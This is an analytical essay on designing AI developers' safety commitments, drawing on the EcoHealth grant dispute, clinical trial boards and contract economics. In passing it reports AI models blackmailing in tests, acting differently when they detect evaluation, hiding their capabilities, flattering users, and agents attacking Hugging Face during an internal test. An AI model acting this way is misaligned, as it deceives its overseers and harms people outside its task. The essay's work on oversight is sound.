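EcoHealth's point about numbers has some merit. In the later report, five of seven mice survived infection with the parent virus, compared with two of eight infected with an altered one. Baric expected a statistical test to show a real difference. By Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. However, the clause was about growth, not survival, and a safety rule can reasonably be triggered by weaker evidence than a journal would require. The real fault was that nobody had decided how much evidence the rule needed, which a trial plan would have specified before the first result.

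The disagreement over dates also affects which rule applied. EcoHealth's dates place the experiment in the grant year whose award notice omitted the clause, while NIH's place it under a notice that required an immediate report but no automatic stop. Neither notice contained the plain instruction to stop, though HHS treats the condition as binding throughout.

NIH asked for the original laboratory records in November 2021 and again in January 2022. EcoHealth did not have them and forwarded the requests to the Wuhan institute, which never supplied them. EcoHealth's agreement with the institute had not guaranteed access to its records. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*, an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that NIH had also given limited guidance on how to follow the clause and had not pursued the late report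 for nearly two years. The auditors did not judge which side was right about the experiment.

The sanctions came slowly. NIH ended the Wuhan institute's share of the grant in August 2022, and HHS barred the institute from federal funding for ten years in September 2023. HHS suspended EcoHealth in May 2024, then barred it and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years in January 2025 (House Oversight Committee, *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak*, 2025). By then, more than five years had passed since the grant year in question ended. HHS based its decision on the missed report, the missing records and what it considered inaccurate statements by EcoHealth.

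### What carries over to AI training

AI developers could copy the way clinical trials separate the people who want the work to continue from the people who judge whether it should. When OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August 2026, it had written the safety requirements itself and decided that it met them, whereas a trial board has no product waiting for release. Outside evaluators embedded in AI companies could do part of a trial board's job, but developers can't completely copy the secrecy of a trial. They need test results to fix a model, so they will usually know how it is doing before any board does.

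AI developers can also use a default stop, and in one respect it suits AI better than medicine. Patients in a stopped trial may lose a treatment that was helping them, and restarting the trial can be very difficult. A developer can save a checkpoint, investigate, and resume training from the same place, so a pause need not destroy the work, though it may still be expensive, as OpenAI's was.

Recorded amendments are the easiest part to adopt, and Anthropic already publishes dated versions of its policy with a list of changes. However, trial investigators usually amend their plan without seeing the interim results. Anthropic narrowed a security standard just before it released Claude Opus 4, and redefined its threshold for AI research just before a Risk Report. Both changes may have been sensible, but the people who made them knew a good deal about the models they would affect. The EcoHealth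 grant also shows that someone has to check that a safety clause is still there after each renewal.

The statistics are much harder to transfer. Trial boundaries work because the outcome, such as death within 28 days, means the same thing for the first patient and the last. Tests of AI models become less informative as models improve, and a model may behave differently once it detects a test. Virus growth is closer to a stable outcome, but the two sides still could not agree on how to measure it.

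Stopping boundaries also assume that each patient adds largely independent information. A thousand tests of one model all use the same weights and may share the same blind spot. If the results of any two tests had a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 tests would estimate the model's average failure rate only about as precisely as 91 independent ones (1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.01)). Other doctors can also repeat a misleading trial, but a developer usually has only one large training run to learn from.

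The FDA can order a halt to a drug trial while it investigates an unexpected injury. NIH had less power, because it controlled only its own money and could not make a laboratory in China hand over its notebooks. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives a regulator a similar power to halt a training run.

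## How to write commitments for hazards nobody has named

No regulator in California or New York can halt a training run over an unexpected hazard, so much depends on what developers promise in their own frameworks. Developers have to write those promises before they know what the hazard will be, and keep them when stopping has become expensive. Economists have long studied similar problems, mostly those faced by governments and savers.

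### Why a good plan may not survive

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can do badly by choosing what looks best at each moment. Suppose a certain flood plain is best left without houses. Once houses stand there, the best response is to protect them with dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never build levees, but people who expect it to give in will build anyway, and then it does give in. The government would have done better to ban building there.

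In the two-period version of the argument, a later policy affects welfare directly and also through what people do beforehand because they expect it. Call the later policy π₂ and people's earlier decisions x₁. A government that chooses π₂ when the time comes treats x₁ as fixed, so it leaves out this term:

(change in x₁ per unit of π₂) × (change in welfare per unit of x₁)

The government's choice is the best one only if that term is zero. The government considers all the future effects of its choice, but it goes wrong because the people who built the houses had already predicted that choice.

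The equivalent of the houses for an AI developer is the computing contracts, launch dates and hiring plans that assume training will continue. If everyone expects the company to carry on whatever happens, few people will prepare for a stop, which will make stopping very expensive. So a promise to pause can be useful even if the developer never has to pause, as long as staff believe it and prepare the safeguards.

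A promise without exceptions has a different problem, because the developer will learn things that the people who wrote it did not know. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied this trade-off in a person who is saving money. The person may later have an urgent need that nobody else can observe, but also expects to be tempted to overspend. In advance, the person wants to maximise the average of

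θU(c) + W(k)

Here c is spending now, k is savings, U and W measure how much the person values each, and θ is the strength of the need. When the time comes, the person maximises θU(c) + βW(k) instead. Because β is less than 1, savings count for less than they did in the plan.

Under conditions that Amador and colleagues derive, the best rule sets a minimum level of savings and leaves people completely free above it. People who report the most extreme needs get no extra freedom, because at that end they would overspend whatever their true needs were. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, corrected two of the results and showed that the best rule may make people waste money to use an exception.

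A developer could likewise set a minimum standard for its safeguards and leave the rest to its staff's judgment. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy does this for chemical and biological weapons. The developer could also make exceptions burdensome, such as by requiring a long written defence that outsiders review, so that nobody uses them lightly.

According to Amador and colleagues, the trade-off disappears if an outsider can observe and verify the new information, because the rule can then depend on it directly. For AI, this is a good argument for giving evaluators inside access. If they can establish whether a strange result is harmless, the developer needs neither a rigid rule nor much discretion.

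Even a well-informed outsider can't list every possibility in advance. The economists Halac and Yared, who extended the savings model to persistent shocks, make this point about constitutional limits on government spending. Economists who study incomplete contracts therefore ask who decides when a contract doesn't cover something. Grossman and Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish the specific rights listed in a contract from residual rights, which cover everything else.

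Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), illustrates this with a power plant built next to a coal mine. The contract specifies the quantity, quality and price of the coal, but nobody can list every impurity that may matter. Ten years later ash becomes a problem, and the mine can supply high-ash coal without breaking the contract. The mine's owner holds the residual rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves out, and can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal. A developer that writes its own framework and decides everything the framework omits is in much the same position as the mine's owner.

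A contract can also transfer control when circumstances change. Hart describes a model by Aghion and Bolton in which a manager runs a company while it does well and an investor takes over when it does badly. Kaplan and Strömberg found clauses like this in real venture capital contracts, where the investor may get control of the board if earnings fall below a set level, even though the manager has broken no promise. Such clauses suit late hazards, because a developer may have done nothing wrong when its model acquires an unplanned ability.

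### A worked example

Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of posing a certain hazard. A warning test catches 60% of hazardous models and gives a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. The harm would be a loss of 100 units, and stopping permanently would be a loss of 10.

Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be hazardous. The test would catch 30 of them and miss 20. It would also give false alarms on 95 of the 950 safe models, so only 24% of its 125 warnings would be genuine. The table gives the average cost per model under different responses to a warning.

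| Response to a warning | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop for good | 0.125 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 | 3.25 |
| Always carry on | 0.05 × 100 | 5 |
| Stop only in real cases, if free follow-up can identify them | 0.03 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 | 2.3 |
| Pause at a cost of 1, and stay stopped unless staff show the model is safe; follow-up is conclusive | 0.125 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 | About 2.4 |
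| The same pause; follow-up settles nothing | 0.125 × 1 + 0.125 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 | About 3.4 |

After a warning, the expected harm from carrying on is 24 (24% of 100), while the loss from stopping is 10. But much of the harm may fall on other people. A developer that counts only 30% of the total harm compares 7.2 with 10 and carries on, as would any developer that counts less than about 42%.

That developer would still investigate without a rule if the follow-up were conclusive. By its own estimate, pausing and then stopping in real cases would cost 3.4 on average (1 + 0.24 × 10), which is less than 7.2. But if the follow-up settled nothing, the developer would resume, and the average cost per model would be slightly over 5. The default stop makes a difference only when staff have looked into a warning and still can't explain it.

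Stopping by default isn't always right. If the loss from stopping for good were greater than 24, even a developer that counted all the harm would do better to continue after an unresolved warning. A default stop is therefore easier to justify for one training run than for a whole company.

Missed hazards account for 2 of the 2.4 units of loss under the conclusive pause, and no rule about warnings can reduce that part. A test that caught 80% of hazardous models, with the same false-alarm rate, would lower the total to about 1.5. Without a test, there are no warnings, and the loss is 5 under every rule in the table.

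This last case is the most important one the model doesn't cover, because a hazard nobody has named usually has no test of its own, and nobody would know its probability. The model also leaves out competitors, harm that occurs during testing, and the possibility that a developer avoids a test whose result it may not like.

### A category for everything else

A catch-all clause covers hazards that fit none of the named categories, but few developers have a usable one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks and gave no company more than 10% for looking for previously unknown kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, might reveal new risks, but neither describes a process for finding them. The scores cover only written promises,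 so a company may do more in practice.

Meta goes further than most by allowing for "entirely new risk domains" and promising to design tests for them. However, its process starts only when a model can enable a threat scenario from beginning to end, so it may miss a hazard at an earlier stage.

Google DeepMind has added hazard categories as it recognised them. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. An April 2026 update added lower "tracked" levels to catch less extreme risks sooner, but only in certain fields the company had already chosen.

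A catch-all clause is hard to enforce because a company that promises to act on "any other severe risk" can usually argue that a particular result isn't severe enough. A promise to search for new risks is easier to check. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), also from SaferAI, calls for red-teaming by insiders and outsiders that isn't restricted to a list of risks. Its example is a model that can read very long documents, which might help with biological weapons by using material the user supplies, even if it learned little about them in training. A company could promise a set number of testers and hours, and set levels of access, and outsiders could check whether it had kept that promise.

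A developer can also prepare its response without knowing the hazard. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends this for governments, since they can feasibly define what they must be able to do across many possible futures but cannot rank the risks accurately. A developer could promise that, within a stated time, it can cut a model's network access, restore an earlier version and warn affected organisations. NVIDIA already commits to regular safety drills, which could test such a promise.

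### A default stop on unexplained results

Another clause would pause the work after a worrying result until staff can explain it. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines include a similar rule for serious alerts that nobody acknowledges. Campos and colleagues propose pausing development whenever safeguards fall short of the required standard. Most published commitments are weaker. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than half the available marks for its commitment to halt, and xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

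The main drawback is false alarms. If each test has a 10% false-alarm rate, a developer that runs 20 independent tests on a safe model has an 88% chance of at least one pause. After several needless pauses, staff may start to explain warnings away. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a warning by the researcher Schuett that the high cost of pausing encourages developers to comply only superficially.

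A narrow pause would reduce that pressure. It could cover only the affected run, which staff can later resume from a checkpoint. The developer should also write down in advance what will count as an explanation. If staff blame a broken scorer, for example, they should have to repair it and show that the strange result disappears.

### Forecasts that make surprise measurable

Recording expectations in advance makes it easier to tell whether a result is surprising. Belfield wants developers to share forecasts with governments before training, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends predicting which thresholds a model will cross and checking those predictions during training. A developer could commit to pausing and investigating if the results fall too far outside its forecast.

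*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a useful example of a recorded forecast. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40.

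By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. Results from the two task sets aren't directly comparable, but 27 hours is close to Cotra's original median, so her forecast may have been better than she thought in March.

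One surprising measurement is a poor reason for a long halt. Suppose a developer predicts the results of 20 separate measurements, with an 80% interval for each. A well-calibrated forecaster would miss four of them on average. If the measurements were independent, eight or more misses would happen only about 3% of the time, so eight might be a reasonable trigger for a pause.

A developer could evade this clause by making its intervals so wide that nothing would fall outside them. To guard against this, it could have outsiders make the forecasts, or it could score forecasters on the width of their intervals as well as their accuracy.

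Something that nobody has thought to measure is harder to forecast. A forecast of Claude Opus 4's test scores would probably not have included a rate of blackmail. But staff could forecast how many serious incidents will fit none of their existing categories. If they expected 2 and found 12, they would have good reason to pause, even if no single incident seemed to justify it.

### Limits set before the final training run

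SaferAI proposes doing most of the safety work before the final training run begins. Campos and colleagues start with a risk tolerance, the most risk the developer may accept, preferably stated as a probability of a given amount of harm per year. In aviation, for example, the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane.

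The developer then turns its tolerance into pairs of thresholds, one for the model's ability and one for the safeguards that ability would require. In an invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must have a stated level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If the developer can't meet the safeguard threshold, it pauses development.

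*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives two reasons for settling this early: some safeguards take a long time to build, and a developer with no release date to meet is under less pressure to compromise. The second reason also follows from Kydland and Prescott's argument, because the developer decides before anyone has made investments that would sway the decision.

Developers have adopted little of this. Every company in Stelling and colleagues' comparison scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often attackers can get past a model's refusals.

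The paired thresholds cover only abilities that somebody has listed. The risk tolerance is broader because it limits the total harm, whatever the cause. But in practice the developer estimates that total by adding up the scenarios it has imagined, so hazards it hasn't imagined count as zero. SaferAI describes the tolerance as a budget that a developer can divide among different abilities. A developer could leave part of that budget unassigned, perhaps a fifth, to allow for hazards missing from the list. Reserving nothing is almost certainly too little, though any particular share would be a guess.

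Some safety engineers would start the whole safety argument this early. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers make throughout its development, and that testing is only one step. They object that AI safety cases mostly rely on the developer not having found problems at release. A developer following their approach would also have to justify its training data and methods.

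Writing such an argument can also reveal new problems. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) describes Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4, which took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people. The report examined nine routes to catastrophe, and Bowman mentions a file permissions problem that nobody had been tracking but that mattered to two or three of those routes. The report came out after the model's release, so this work could not affect the release decision. A developer would have to start well before training to use such findings in time.

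### How often to test

Limits set in advance also need to allow for progress between tests. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months.

| Time between tests | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months, as Naver aims for | 1.8 times |
| 6 months, the longest Microsoft allows | 3.2 times |
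| 12 months | 10 times |

From 2019 through 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, so they could almost double in the six months between tests. To keep growth between tests that low at the current pace, a developer would have to test about every three months. The buffer must also cover the time needed to prepare safeguards. If tests were six months apart and safeguards took another three months, horizons could grow by a factor of 5.7 before the safeguards were ready, and the buffer would have to be at least that large.

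The doubling time seems fairly reliable. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If that also holds for the 3.6-month figure, horizons grow by a factor of about 2.9 to 3.6 in six months. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human task times could shift them by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to more than four months of progress. A threshold based on a particular horizon could therefore take effect several months early or late.

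Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that these trends describe real work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If he is right, less frequent tests might be enough for hazards that depend on messy, open-ended work. Hacking may be more like the benchmark tasks, because a model can often check whether an attack has worked.

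A developer can depend less on any one trend by testing after a set time or a set increase in compute, whichever comes first. Of the 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' comparison, only Anthropic specified both triggers, and seven scored 10% or less for their commitments on testing frequency.

### Someone to decide what the framework leaves out

When a result fits none of the clauses, somebody still has to decide whether to continue. Most of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues studied don't make clear who that is. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero on having an executive risk officer. The clearest example of such an officer was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. G42 was the only company with a formal management committee for AI risk, though SaferAI had helped write its framework.

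*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends a risk officer who advises and challenges senior managers but does not make the risk decisions. This officer would still depend on the company for a job. The vetoes OpenAI introduced in September 2026 have the same weakness, because everyone who holds them works for OpenAI.

An outside body is more independent, but the company under review may restrict what that body publishes, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment in October 2026. None of the 12 frameworks includes a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

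Giving the decision to outsiders also has a drawback. Hart notes that managers who lose control have less reason to develop new ideas, because somebody else can veto those ideas. In an AI company, a team might report fewer strange results if every report meant losing control of its training run.

As in the venture capital contracts, control could pass to outsiders only under certain conditions. For example, if an automated alert remained unexplained for 14 days, an outside panel similar to a clinical trial's monitoring board could decide whether the training run may resume. The training team would make all other decisions. Because the alert is automatic, staff couldn't avoid the panel by keeping quiet. They could still close the alert with a weak explanation, and an explanation of a model's behaviour is much harder to verify than a company's earnings, so the panel would also need to see a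 sample of closed alerts.

### No loosening while a trigger is live

A developer can escape any of these clauses if it can rewrite them just before they would apply. Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI wrote its Critical standard when Astra was already waiting for release. A further clause could freeze the relevant rules from the first warning until the responsible person or body closes the case in writing. The developer could still make them stricter.

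Neither company appears to have adopted such a freeze, and few people, if any, seem to have proposed one for AI. The closest precedent is the rule that an ethics board must generally approve changes to a US clinical trial.

Some AI frameworks have done nearly the opposite. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) discusses a provision that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. The paper approves of the provision's openness and clear conditions, but notes that it relaxes a commitment instead of improving protection. Stelling and colleagues found a similar provision in OpenAI's framework and warn that such clauses make a developer's safety depend on what its competitors do. A freeze would suspend these provisions when a developer most wanted to use them.

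A freeze could also lock in a bad rule. Anthropic's original threshold for models that could survive and spread without human help was stricter than the company later thought necessary. One solution is to apply a looser rule only from the next model onwards and let an outside body approve urgent exceptions. The freeze should begin when training does. Otherwise, a developer that expected a bad result could loosen the rule just before the test. The developer could still reinterpret the existing wording, so it should have to publish any interpretation it relies on.

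### Halting before training, or releasing gradually

All these clauses depend on some sign of trouble, which some hazards may not give. If a hazard can develop during training and stay hidden, there is a case for halting before the next training run starts. Stelling and colleagues say that some harms may be irreversible, that dangerous abilities may arrive before the safeguards do, and that a model may conceal what it can do. These are some of the premises for a halt, though Stelling and colleagues do not call for one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the leading developers could stop, or that others could stop them, but his reason is how fast AI is accelerating AI research, not hidden hazards.

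In the worked example, the case for a halt depends on the size of the possible harm. With no usable test, training the model has an expected loss of 5, while stopping beforehand has a loss of 10. If the possible harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the expected loss from training rises to 50 and the halt is clearly better. People who think training could cause an irreversible catastrophe will therefore favour a halt even if they think the catastrophe is unlikely. Nobody has reliable figures for either the probability or the harm.

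A developer should also lose less by halting early than by halting late, because it hasn't yet spent the computing power or promised customers a product. But it is unclear when the halt should end. If a hazard appears only during training, waiting won't reveal it. The developer could use the time to build better containment, or monitors that catch a stated share of staged violations, and resume once those were ready. It would then need to set thresholds for these safeguards too.

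People who favour gradual release (often called iterative deployment) think real use is the best way to discover unexpected hazards. Testers can't reproduce everything that millions of users do, so the developer releases a model in stages and watches what happens. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* supports a limited version of this view, suggesting that developers could use records of real use to measure harm more directly than tests do and to correct risk estimates that were too optimistic.

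Releasing a model in stages can give developers a chance to find a rare fault before it has occurred many times. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, a first stage of 30,000 uses has a 95% chance of producing it at least once. On average the fault would occur three times in that stage, far less often than in a full release.

Gradual release works only if someone recognises the fault. In OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update, real users encountered the problem, but the company was measuring whether they liked the responses. Gradual release also doesn't prevent harm that occurs earlier, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

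Gradual release with measurements of harm is probably the best available method for faults the developer can reverse, such as flattery. It is a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, since even one success could be a catastrophe. If a developer has serious reason to expect an ability like that, and has neither a usable test nor safeguards it trusts, it should commit to not starting the training run.
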